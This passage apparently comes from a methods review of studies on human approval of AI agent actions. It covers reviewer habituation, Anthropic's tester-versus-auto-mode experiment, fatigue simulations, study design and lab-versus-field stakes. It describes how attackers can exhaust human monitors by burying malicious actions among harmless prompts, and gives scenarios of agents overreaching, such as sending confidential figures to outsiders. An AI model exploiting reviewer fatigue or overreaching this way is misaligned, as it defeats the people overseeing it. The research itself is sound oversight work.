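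Decision times fell much sooner than responses did. In the replication, people spent a median of 9.3 seconds on the last plain dialog of the repetition phase if they saw one dialog, 3.0 seconds if they saw three and 2.0 seconds if they saw twenty. Most of the fall in time came by the third dialog, but only about half of the fall in responses did. A researcher who stops a pilot when decision times level off may therefore stop too early.

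Busse and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which participants had to reject messages from an unknown sender. With the plain dialog, the rate of wrong approvals was 16 points higher for people who had first answered twenty ordinary dialogs than for people who had answered one. With the mouse sweep, nearly all of that difference disappeared. But people in the twenty-dialog group also met far fewer bad messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of rarity. A study of agent prompts can avoid this by giving everyone the same share of unsafe requests and varying only how early the first one appears.

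None of these dialogs interrupted other work, and the 2013 and 2014 versions did not involve a security decision. The results show that people can stop reading a dialog within a couple of minutes, but not how quickly developers stop reading approval prompts.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran the largest test with an actual coding agent, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer. It published the test in August 2026 to support making automated review the default in Claude Code.

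Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
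| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 11.6% to 15.8% for the testers and 87.0% to 90.7% for auto mode. The gap is 75 percentage points, with an interval from 73 to 78, which is too large to be explained by chance in who took part. However, these intervals treat every command as a separate test, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it reused a small set, auto mode's 937 blocks are less independent than they look, and its catch rate for dangerous commands in general is less certain.

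The table suggests that people may not catch what the software misses. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The 116 commands may have been the least obvious ones, and a person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better than testers who answered prompts throughout a session.

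The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, but this finding is less certain. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized the command's position, how many testers got past fifty prompts, or who those testers were.

Selection could produce those two figures even if nobody's attention faded. Suppose half of the testers catch 29% of dangerous commands at any point in a session and the other half catch 5%. If only the second half work fast enough to reach fifty prompts, the early rate is 17% and the late rate is 5%. Placing the dangerous command at random would help only if the vendor also tracked testers who stopped before reaching their assigned prompt.

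The published figures put a rough upper limit on the size of the late group. If no stage of the session had a catch rate above 17%, at most about 28% of testers, or 300 people, can have seen the command after fifty prompts, because a larger late group would have brought the overall rate below 13.6%. With 300 people, a catch rate of 5% has an interval from about 3% to 8%. With 60 people, the interval would be about 2% to 14%, which nearly reaches the early rate.

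Auto mode's block rate stayed flat no matter how late the command came, which suggests that late commands were not much harder to recognize, at least for software. Together with the older studies of warnings, this makes it likely that testers did become less careful. It does not show which of the four processes was responsible, and the true drop could be well below 12 points.

Even if the whole decline is real, it accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept catching 17% of the commands, as they did early in the session, they would still have approved about 874 of the 1,053. They actually approved 910, so the decline can explain only about 36 of the misses, or 4%.

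Testers therefore missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when they were relatively fresh. "Early" may mean after several prompts, and the warning studies suggest that much of the drop in attention has happened by then. Testers may also have brought habits from other software, since people can carry habituation over from ordinary notifications to warnings that resemble them. Rare danger, distracting work and low stakes could have contributed too. Lengthening the session alone will not show which of these factors caused the misses.

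The 13.6% is limited evidence of how well testers judged commands, because their wrongful refusal rate is missing. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, their *d′* would be about 0.78, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 10%, it would be about 0.18, and they could hardly tell a dangerous command from a routine one. Users in production refuse about 3% of prompts, but these testers may have behaved differently. Anthropic also doesn't give a wrongful refusal rate for auto mode in the experiment.

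The participants' expertise is also uncertain. Anthropic's chart labels them "paid developers", while the article calls them professional testers. Someone who tests websites for a living may not recognize a destructive shell command, and would then approve it even after reading it carefully.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and it published the result to justify changing that product's default. It had a say in the commands, the environment and which figures to release. Each could favor auto mode, particularly if the dangerous commands resembled those the software was built to block. However, an outside vendor recorded the answers, the testers did not know what was being measured, and the published counts are consistent with each other. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want the data and an independent repeat, but it doesn't justify assuming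 that the counts are wrong. There is good evidence that these testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about how fast people's attention fades.

### Simulated reviewers who tire by formula

Long studies with people are expensive, so some researchers simulate the reviewer instead. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks how many of an agent's actions software should pass to a person if people get worse as the prompts pile up. The simulated person catches a dangerous action with probability

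*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of prompts so far and *C* is the person's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the person catches everything for the first 25 prompts. The probability then falls by two percentage points per prompt, to 50% at prompt 50 and 20% at prompt 65, where it stays.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, most of which should have gone to a person. In the simulation, with a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer raised that share to 57%, because harmless prompts used up attention the reviewer needed for dangerous ones.

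That conclusion comes from the formula, as Turan states plainly. A simpler invented example shows how much depends on it. An agent makes 100 requests, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. One policy shows the person all 100. The other shows only the 30 that look riskiest to the software, and the dangerous request is among them 80% of the time. The chance of catching it depends on the assumed reviewer:

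| Assumed reviewer | All 100 shown | Only 30 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, capacity 25 | 56% | 79% |
| Turan's formula, capacity 80 | 96% | 80% |
| Catches 17% for the first 50 prompts, then 5% | 11% | 14% |
| Catches 13.6% throughout | 14% | 11% |

The better policy switches from each row to the next. Nothing about the agent or the software differs between the rows.

The third row uses Anthropic's figures as if they described a real decline. In that case, people early in a session already catch less than Turan's simulated reviewer does when most exhausted, which is 20%. Turan notes that the model is optimistic in starting with a perfect reviewer. When an attacker buries a malicious action among enough harmless ones, the attack's success rate levels off at about 80%, because the simulated reviewer never catches less than 20%.

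Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, varied their assumption about reviewer fatigue. In their simulated sessions of ten tasks, each prompt made the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. With their central fatigue setting, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and 31% when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees. But the ranking of the policies changed with the fatigue settings, so they treat the simulation as a test of how sensitive the result is to the fatigue assumption. Their 21,840 trials give a precise result for the assumed reviewer, but running more would not show how quickly a real reviewer tires.

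Before a study with people, such simulations can show which part of the fatigue curve would change a design decision, so that the researcher can plan to measure it. In the invented example, the most useful finding would be whether people who have answered 30 prompts still catch unsafe actions much more often than people who have answered 80.

### Choosing the length, the breaks and the return visits

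The best guide to session length is a log of ordinary work with the same agent. If developers typically answer sixty prompts in an afternoon, a twelve-prompt study covers only the beginning of that work. Without a log, about sixty prompts is a reasonable target, because the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment applies to commands after the fiftieth. At one prompt every ninety seconds, sixty prompts take an hour and a half. The forty-prompt login session takes less time and is still far longer than most, but its results should not be generalized to a whole working day.

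Squeezing sixty prompts into twenty minutes would be a poor substitute for a long session. It would repeat the prompts often but include little of the long, dull stretch in which vigilance declines, and it would make the prompts more prominent than they are at work. Sessions should also end after a set amount of work instead of a set time. With a time limit, quick workers see more prompts than slow ones, which creates the same selection problem that affects Anthropic's early and late figures. If there has to be a deadline, the late unsafe request should come well before it, so that hurrying isn't mistaken for fading attention.

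Before the session starts, the researcher assigns each participant to see their first unsafe request either early, say around the fifth prompt, or late, around the fifty-fifth, so that a decline in attention can be measured. Everyone should do the same work and receive full pay for finishing. The report should include people who leave before their unsafe request appears and the prompt at which each one left, because a tedious interface may lead the least patient participants to quit, making it seem safer than it is.

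Breaks can improve a result. If everyone stops for coffee after fifty prompts and the dangerous command is the fifty-first, the study measures rested people. Participants need a break in a long session, but it should come at the same stage of the work for every interface, with many prompts between it and the unsafe request. Software should log the time since each person last paused. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks and sharing long oversight work among several people. Whether this helps is a separate question, which a study can test by assigning some participants to rotate and others to continue.

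Repeat sessions matter most when a new interface depends on looking different, because a striking prompt may do well at first only because it is new, and that novelty may outlast an hour's session. They also show how much attention recovers overnight. A study could hold three sessions, on Monday, Tuesday and the following Monday, and randomly assign each participant to see their first unsafe request early on the first day, late on the first day, early on the second or late on the last. Comparing the catch rate late on the first day with the rate early on the second measures overnight recovery, and comparing the early rates on those two days shows how much of the decline remained after a night's rest.

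The plan needs many more participants than a single session does, since each person supplies only one first response, and some will drop out. Of the 134 students who began the three-week app experiment, 32 did not continue past the first week, even though the final week paid twice as much as each of the others. The people who stay may be more conscientious than those who leave, so a catch rate from the last visit probably makes the interface look more effective than it is. The researcher can check for this by comparing how the two groups behaved on the first day.

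## Deciding whether each person sees one interface or several

A study that relies on each person's first unsafe request gets only one response per participant. A researcher comparing two approval prompts could get twice as many responses by having everyone use both. That is a within-subjects design, in which each participant uses more than one interface. In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one.

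### What each design gains and loses

Some people read prompts much more carefully than others. In a between-subjects study, chance may put more of the careful people in one group, so the groups have to be large. A within-subjects study compares each person with themselves. A careful person does well with both interfaces, so the difference between their two results depends much less on how careful they are.

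When each person uses both interfaces, a very small study can be enough to detect a difference between them. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a test in which eight people used two interfaces to answer questions about records of agents' work. For each person, the analysis subtracts the score with one interface from the score with the other. If the interfaces were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one as the other, which gives 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 equally likely patterns. All eight people would do better with the same interface in only 2 of the 256, or 0.8%.

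Showing each person both interfaces reduces the number of people needed, by an amount that depends on how consistent people are. If results vary equally with both interfaces and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two results, a between-subjects study needs 2/(1 − *ρ*) times as many people for the same precision. It needs twice as many if *ρ* is 0 and four times as many if *ρ* is 0.5. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalyzed a survey in which 453 people gave their views on government spending twice, once with the word "welfare" and once with "assistance to the poor". Using both answers gave a standard error of 0.033, compared with 0.070 for the first answers alone. Matching the smaller error with one answer per person would have taken about four and a half times as many people.

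The drawback of showing each person several interfaces is carry-over, where using one interface changes how a person behaves with the next. Someone who has used one approval prompt may have learned what a dangerous command looks like, and if they caught an unsafe request, they will be more suspicious. Both would raise their catch rate with the next interface. Habituation would lower it, because a person who has just clicked "yes" forty times carries that habit over to the next interface.

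Suspicion is the hardest of these to avoid in a safety study, because people meet their first unsafe request only once.

### What counterbalancing can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which the researcher randomly assigns half of the participants to use interface A first and the other half to use B first. If using either interface first raises the catch rate on the second by ten points, both interfaces' averages rise by five points and the difference between them stays the same.

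Counterbalancing fails when one interface leaves more behind than the other. Suppose A explains why a command is dangerous, while B shows only the command. New users catch 40% of unsafe requests with A and 20% with B. People who start with A learn what to look for and still catch 40% after moving to B. People who start with B learn little, and catch 44% with A. These figures are invented:

| Order | Catch rate with first interface | Catch rate with second interface |
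|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 40% | B: 40% |
| B, then A | B: 20% | A: 44% |

Interface A averages 42% and interface B averages 30%. This 12-point gap understates A's real lead of 20 points, because what people learned from using A also improved their results with B.

Liu and Zhang give the general formula. Write *τ* for A's true lead among new users. Write *δ* for the carry-over gap, which is the boost that A gets from coming after B minus the boost that B gets from coming after A. The counterbalanced average then estimates

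*τ* + *δ*/2

Here *δ* is 4 − 20 = −16, so the estimate is 20 − 8 = 12. Recruiting more people only makes that estimate more precise.

The error can reverse the result. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial of an opioid that relieves back pain. Patients who take the drug first and the placebo second go through withdrawal during the placebo period. Their pain is so severe that the drug appears to make back pain worse.

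Ho and Min suggest a break between conditions if carry-over effects fade with time. A night's rest would partly undo habituation, but someone who has caught an agent uploading a password file will probably still remember it a week later.

Researchers sometimes test for carry-over by checking whether A's lead is the same in both halves of the study, but this test is weak. Liu and Zhang calculate that the spending survey had an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 points on its three-point scale, but that a carry-over gap had to reach 0.34 points for the same chance of detection. Finding no carry-over may therefore just mean the study was too small. Using the test to choose the analysis also makes the reported uncertainty misleading. With a gap of 0.19 points, the resulting "95%" intervals would contain the true effect only 43% of the time.

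A safer plan is to base the main result on the first interface each person used. Random assignment makes this a valid between-subjects comparison whatever happens afterwards, but the plan loses the extra precision of comparing each person's results across interfaces.

A within-subjects study can still be useful despite carry-over. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2026), in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, varied the design of six political science experiments with 13,163 people. They found that repeated measurement made the effects look somewhat smaller, but still recommend it for many purposes because it adds precision. However, those were survey experiments, and discovering that an agent may act against its user's interests seems likely to change a person's behavior more than answering a similar question twice.

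### Sixteen people and two consent screens

*Options, Not Clicks* reports a within-subjects test of ConLeash, a system that lets users limit what "Always Allow" covers. With the ordinary prompts in the test, choosing "Always Allow" for a file-search tool lets the agent search anywhere from then on. ConLeash offers narrower permissions, such as searching one folder, and prompts the user again if the agent goes beyond them.

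Sixteen people took part in individual sessions of about an hour. To compare the two interfaces, each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". The researchers counterbalanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with which interface. They replayed recorded agent actions, so the agent behaved the same way for everyone. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request. For example, after emailing a project update to a client as asked, it tried to send confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

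Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 people showed this pattern. They also rated ConLeash higher on all four statements about the prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Ordinary prompts (median) | ConLeash (median) |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what I was authorizing | 4 | 5 |
| The prompts were not too disruptive | 3 | 4 |
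| I could decide quickly | 3 | 4 |
| Later actions stayed within what I intended | 3 | 5 |

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. A within-subjects design suits questions about preference, because only someone who has used both interfaces can say which they prefer. Sixteen people are enough to show a preference this strong. The 95% interval for 15 out of 16 runs from about 70% to nearly 100%, so most people like these participants would probably agree. But the participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and one of the researchers moderated every session by video call, which may have made some of them more polite about the new system. They also did three further tasks with ConLeash alone before filling in the final questionnaire, so they had twice as much practice with it as with the other interface.

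The behavioral result is harder to interpret. People who started with ConLeash saw that a permission could be limited to one folder, and may then have avoided the unlimited "Always Allow" in the ordinary prompts. People who started with the ordinary prompts had not yet seen that option. Counterbalancing cannot remove a carry-over effect that runs in only one direction, and this one would exaggerate the difference between the interfaces. The published results do not separate the two orders. Using only each person's first interface would leave about eight people per group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. For instance, if four of eight people caught an unsafe request, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

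The study also doesn't report how many of the unsafe actions people refused with each interface. *Options, Not Clicks* argues that ConLeash made people safer because its permissions were narrower and it asked again when the agent exceeded them. That gave participants a chance to refuse the email to the outsiders, but they may not have taken it.

### Rules written in advance

Yan tested whether people are better protected when they set standing rules before the agent starts work, and measured which overreach actions got through. The study used a between-subjects design, so each person saw only one interface. A within-subjects design would have been awkward because writing rules makes people think about what they would allow, and they cannot forget those thoughts before trying the next interface. They would also have recognized the same overreach actions the second time, unless Yan had written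 several equally difficult days.

Yan recruited the participants through a commercial testing site on 4 and 5 August 2026. The 113 people in the analysis averaged about 11 minutes. In the simulated day, the assistant sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach.

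| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more of the seven overreach actions went ahead per person. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the actions the day required went ahead in all three groups.

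The rules themselves let little overreach through. Most of them were "ask" rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The group faced 245 overreach actions in total, seven for each person:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants had approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the day began that the assistant should never take a certain action, then set an "ask" rule and got a prompt for that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

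"Ask" was a reasonable choice for people who didn't know what was coming. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", although a "never" rule would not have stopped any necessary work.

The rules did not clearly save time either. The interval for the difference from per-action approval runs from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Yan expects the rules to save more time with use, because people write them only once, but an 11-minute study is too short to test that.

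It is also unclear why people with rules approved more overreach. They had made some decisions earlier, saw fewer prompts and read different instructions, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. One way to do so would be to add a group that fills in the same four rules but still has to approve every action. If that group also approved more overreach, filling in the rules would be the likely cause.

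### Adding people to only one group

At first, Yan's software assigned people to the three interfaces at random. The group with standing rules ended up much smaller than the others, so Yan recruited more people and put them all in that group. This weakens the comparison because the people recruited later may have differed from the rest. For example, they might have signed up at a different time of day or been less eager to take part.

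Yan therefore repeated the analysis without the late recruits, leaving 94 people, 16 of whom had standing rules. Rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than automated review (4.4 to 33.5). The late recruits did not create the result, but including them made standing rules look slightly better. The published figures imply that they blocked about 44% of overreach, compared with about 35% for the 16 people who came before them.

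This check does not explain why the original group was so small. If each of the 94 people had been equally likely to get any of the three interfaces, a split as uneven as 34, 44 and 16 would happen in only about one in 600 studies. The chances may have been unequal, or more people may have given up when they had to write rules first, since the figures count only people who finished and met the exclusion criteria. If more did give up, those who stayed would probably be more patient than average, which should have helped the group with rules. Uneven dropout is therefore unlikely to explain why that group did worse, but confirming this would require the number of people who started with each interface.

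Researchers can avoid both problems fairly easily. They can assign people in shuffled batches, such as batches of six with two people for each interface, which keeps the groups even from the start. If they need more people later, they should continue assigning them to all the groups. They should also report how many people started and finished with each interface.

### When the interface decides which prompts appear

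Yan also found that people approved 40.3% of the prompts they saw for overreach with per-action approval, 46.1% with automated review and 66.8% with standing rules. The higher rate with standing rules does not necessarily mean that writing rules made people much more careless at the prompt.

The figures for per-action approval and automated review are comparable because everyone in both groups saw prompts for all seven overreach actions. People with standing rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Those who chose "never" had already blocked the action, so the approval rate doesn't include their refusals.

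The share of prompts people approve can be a misleading way to compare interfaces, as an invented example shows. Ten people each face one unsafe request, which six would always refuse and four would always approve. With per-action approval, people approve four of the ten prompts, or 40%. With standing rules, the six choose "never" and the other four choose "ask", so only four prompts appear. People approve all of them, which makes the rate 100%, even though four unsafe actions go ahead under both interfaces.

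Something similar happened in Yan's study when the assistant tried to read private messages. People with standing rules approved 17 of 23 prompts (74%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) for people with per-action approval. But another ten people with rules had chosen "never" and two had chosen "allow", so they saw no prompt. The assistant therefore read the messages of 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%). The gap between the interfaces is 39 points if we count prompts and 19 if we count people.

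Yan's statistical model adjusts for which action each prompt was about and the order of the actions. These adjustments don't correct for differences between interfaces in which people see a given prompt, so Yan does not treat the difference in approval rates as an effect of the rules. The fair comparison is the whole-session outcome, which is the share of all unsafe actions attempted by the agent that went ahead, whether or not a prompt appeared.

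The same problem affects the ConLeash result, which is a share of the decisions people made. Suppose an agent uses one tool ten times. One person always clicks "Always Allow" and another always clicks "Allow". With ordinary prompts, the first person sees one prompt and the second sees ten, so "Always Allow" makes up 1 of 11 decisions, or 9%. With ConLeash, the agent might exceed its narrower permission three times. The first person then sees four prompts while the second still sees ten, so the share rises to 4 of 14, or 29%, although neither person's habits have changed. A person who trusts some tools more than others could produce the same effect alone. This effect may explain some of the reported rise from 13.3% to 46.3%.

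### Combining the two designs

A mixed design varies some things between people and others within each person. Li and colleagues, for example, gave each participant one kind of warning but three different attacks. For approval prompts, a researcher can assign each person one interface and show them several types of unsafe request. The researcher should randomize the order so that each type comes first for some people.

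Another option is to have everyone begin with the ordinary prompt and see only legitimate requests. The researcher then randomly switches half the participants to the new prompt and plants the unsafe request later. During the shared period, the researcher can measure how quickly each person reads and how often they wrongly refuse, and use this to adjust for some of the differences between people. Nobody has seen an unsafe request before the switch, so there is no suspicion to carry over.

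Starting everyone on the same interface can still change the size of the effect. In a survey experiment that Ho and Min cite, learning how little the government spends on foreign aid had a noticeably different effect on people who had already given their opinion than on people who had not. With approval prompts, people who switch may pay extra attention just because the prompt looks new. That is realistic for a company updating a product people already use, but less informative about new customers.

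After the researcher has measured the catch rate, participants can try the other interface and say which they prefer, as in the ConLeash study, without affecting the main result. A researcher who wants to measure carry-over itself can assign people to an interface at random again halfway through, which Ho and Min call sequential randomization. Some people then use B after A and others use B throughout, and comparing the two groups shows the effect of having used A first.

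### Choosing what to compare the new interface with

The size of an improvement depends heavily on the baseline, the interface the new one is compared with. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the ledger did much better than the conventional prompt, but its lead over the chronological log was small and uncertain. The conventional prompt is the better baseline for a company deciding whether to replace a similar prompt. But that comparison can't show why the ledger did better, because the ledger both contained more facts and arranged them differently.

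The log was an evidence-matched control, meaning a baseline that gives people the same facts in another form. To keep the match close, Hossain and colleagues left out of the ledger any statement of whether an action broke the user's instruction, since the log had none either. The ledger still gave people extra useful information because it highlighted the one or two earlier steps that mattered, while people using the log had to find them in a history of up to 12 steps.

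An evidence-matched control also cannot show which part of a new interface had an effect. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the baseline was a rebuilt version of an existing interface, without features such as chat and the live browser. The new interface added highlighting, links to sources, a short summary and the list of requirements together. Any of these could have made people more confident in wrong answers. Finding out which would require more groups, each using the new interface with one feature removed.

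A baseline should also be as good as what people can already get. ConLeash was compared with a baseline that offered only all-or-nothing permission for each tool. *Options, Not Clicks* reports that products such as Claude Code work that way for external tools that users connect, but offer finer control over built-in functions such as running commands. The comparison is therefore fair for connected tools, but ConLeash's advantage over the built-in controls could be smaller.

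## Laboratory stakes and real stakes

Even with a good baseline, participants in most studies have little to lose. The passwords in a planted upload are invented, and participants get the same fee whether or not they approve the upload.

This could make them careless, especially if they trust the researcher to have made everything safe. Other features of a study could make them more careful than usual. People who know that somebody will examine their answers may read a prompt they would skip when alone. They also have no deadline or waiting customer, so stopping the agent causes them less trouble than it would at work. The best evidence on which effects are stronger comes from browser security.

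### Playing a role or using one's own account

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to do small tasks on its website, such as looking up an account balance. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. Another 19 played the role of a doctor and used a test account. The remaining 20 played the same role, with an extra paragraph saying that the doctor wanted to keep the password safe.

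Each of the last three tasks included a sign of an attack. The researchers first removed the lock icon and the "https" that mark a secure connection. Next they removed the picture that each customer had chosen as proof of reaching the real site, and put a maintenance notice in its place. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning that advised against continuing. They recorded whether each person still entered the password:

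| Sign of attack | Withheld password, playing a role | Withheld password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| No lock icon or "https" | 0 of 36 | 0 of 27 |
| Picture missing | 0 of 35 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Full-page warning | 13 of 35 (37%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |

Having their own money at risk seems to have made people more careful, but only when the warning was hard to miss. Stakes can't make people more careful about a danger they haven't noticed. A study without stakes may therefore greatly underestimate how well a conspicuous warning works, while hardly affecting the estimate for a subtle one. However, the warning signs appeared in a fixed order, so comparing them is risky.

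The evidence that stakes affect behavior is weaker than the last row suggests. The 95% interval for the gap in that row, calculated from the counts, runs from about 1 to 52 percentage points. The cleanest comparison excludes the role players who read the extra paragraph about security. Of the other role players, 8 of 18 (44%) withheld their passwords at the warning, and their overall behavior did not differ reliably from that of people using their own accounts (*p* = 0.18). People using their own accounts were reliably more careful than the role players who had read about security (*p* = 0.038) and than the two role-playing groups combined (*p* = 0.037). Oddly, the people who had read about security were the least careful, with 5 of 17 withholding their passwords, though their difference from the other role players could easily be due to chance.

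Schechter and colleagues also left out three people from the own-account group who reported entering their passwords at the warning page, because the software had recorded no password. If they did enter them, *p* for the comparison with all role players rises to about 0.10, and if they didn't, the evidence for an effect is stronger. Familiarity may also have helped the own-account group, since they had chosen their own pictures, while the role players had theirs on an instruction sheet.

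Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argues that the study exaggerated how often people ignore such signs. Participants had come to do online banking on a university campus, and refusing to log in meant failing the task. Patrick suggests a different cover task, such as preparing an investment plan, in which logging in to the bank is a minor step. This is a good objection to the absolute rates, but it matters less for the comparison between groups, because everyone was under similar pressure to finish.

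Patrick also objects that cautious people may have excluded themselves. Three refused to sign the consent form because of security worries, and five said they had forgotten their login details, which may have been an excuse. A commenter who worked with one of the researchers replied that disliking observation is not the same as checking websites carefully. Even if all eight had joined the own-account group and withheld their passwords, 23 of 33 people (70%) would still have logged in without their picture. The researchers also turned away eleven customers who didn't know about the picture or had never used it. Those people would probably not have noticed that it was gone, so it is unclear whether the exclusions raised or lowered the share who logged in without it.

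### Why people ignored warnings in the laboratory

A website's security certificate lets a browser confirm whose site it has reached. When the check fails, the browser shows a warning that users can usually dismiss. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2009 laboratory study in which Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information online. With Firefox 3, 55% continued past the warning to reach their bank, and 60% to reach a university library. People were only slightly more careful with the bank, although a bank account is worth more than a library search.

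In 2011, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues published a repeat of the study with a more representative group. This time, 80% of people using Firefox 3.5 and 72% of those using Internet Explorer 7 continued to their bank. When the researchers asked why, 46% said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task, according to Akhawe and Felt. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a summary by LERSSE, the research group that ran the study, adds that people's actions differed strongly from what they said they would do in everyday life.

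If all of that 46% would have turned back at home, only about 26% to 34% of participants would have continued. That correction is probably too large, because wanting to finish a task is also a common reason to ignore warnings outside the laboratory. Feeling safe in the laboratory is also a convenient excuse for someone who has just learned that they ignored a security warning. Participants' explanations need to be checked against what people do on their own computers.

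### What browser users did on their own computers

Akhawe and Felt provided that check, using reports from Firefox and Chrome users who shared data with the browsers' makers. They counted about 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. This table shows how often users continued past them:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
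| Site may be phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded 77% to 93% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. Those warnings were almost always correct, so users who turned back had usually avoided a real danger. The figures for certificate warnings are harder to interpret because many of those warnings are false alarms, so continuing may have been the right choice.

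People ignored Firefox's certificate warning less often at home (33%) than in the laboratory (55% to 80%). This is good evidence against a general rule that laboratory tests overstate protection. A study can include an ordinary task and a realistic warning and still make people look more careless than they are.

Differences other than missing stakes may explain part of the gap between the laboratory and field results. Firefox had changed the warning's wording since the laboratory studies, and its field figure for certificate warnings came from users of pre-release versions. Laboratory researchers also sent people to sites they knew and gave them a reason to enter. At home, people may meet the warning on a site they barely care about and lose almost nothing by turning back.

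The field results also don't show that people handle approval prompts better at work than in a study. Warnings about malicious sites are nearly always right, whereas most approval prompts concern legitimate actions. Chrome's certificate warning is a closer match because users often saw it when nothing was wrong. They continued past it 70% of the time, and they dismissed its most common version fastest and most often, which is consistent with fatigue. Real stakes may make people more careful with each prompt, but hundreds of harmless prompts may make them less careful.

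### What people say they would do

Questionnaires seem to err in the other direction. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, showed each of 2,092 people one of eleven real messages about software updates and asked how soon they would install the update, or advise a friend to. They compared the answers with 517,932 records of when computers had installed the same updates. The median answer was "within a week" for people's own computers and immediately for a friend's, but the median computer installed the update after a few weeks.

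Part of this gap may come from a difference in timing: the survey asked about the time after seeing the message, but the records counted from the update's release. A computer that was switched off for two weeks therefore looked like one whose owner had ignored the message. Comparing the answers about a friend with the answers about oneself avoids this problem, and shows that people recommend more caution than they say they would practice.

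Broad patterns carried over from the survey to the records. People who usually updated quickly were also quicker with the update in question, though the link was much stronger in the survey. On real computers, the odds of a faster update were more than three times as high when a Flash message mentioned only security, and roughly half as high when a message mentioned a restart. Neither detail, however, made a reliable difference in the survey, where many people seemed not to have noticed what the message said.

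The restart result is uncertain because it compares just two messages, released two years apart. Still, a researcher choosing between two wordings of an approval prompt should be wary of a questionnaire that finds no difference, because people answering it may overlook a detail that would affect them if they faced real consequences.

### What this means for studies of agents

Studies of agent approval combine several of these influences, and some push in opposite directions:

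| Feature of the study | Why the catch rate may be too low | Why it may be too high | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in a prepared environment (Anthropic) | The files are not theirs | They know someone is evaluating them | Whether they believed the dangerous command would run |
| Unpaid volunteers (Hossain and colleagues) | Mistakes cost them nothing | Volunteers may be unusually interested, and judging is their whole task | How they would treat requests in their own accounts |
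| Fictional personal details (Chen and colleagues) | No real information can leak | Instructions told them to avoid privacy violations | How much better they guard their own details |
| Imagined assistant (Wu and colleagues) | The shared data is imaginary | People may describe themselves as more careful than they are | Whether answers about privacy err as answers about updates do |
| Simulated day (Yan) | Nothing happens after a bad approval | The consent screen asked for careful answers | Which influence was stronger |

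According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), participants in the fourth study had to imagine the year 2049, so they could hardly draw on experience to judge how a leak would harm them. Yan also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, which may have offset the request to answer carefully.

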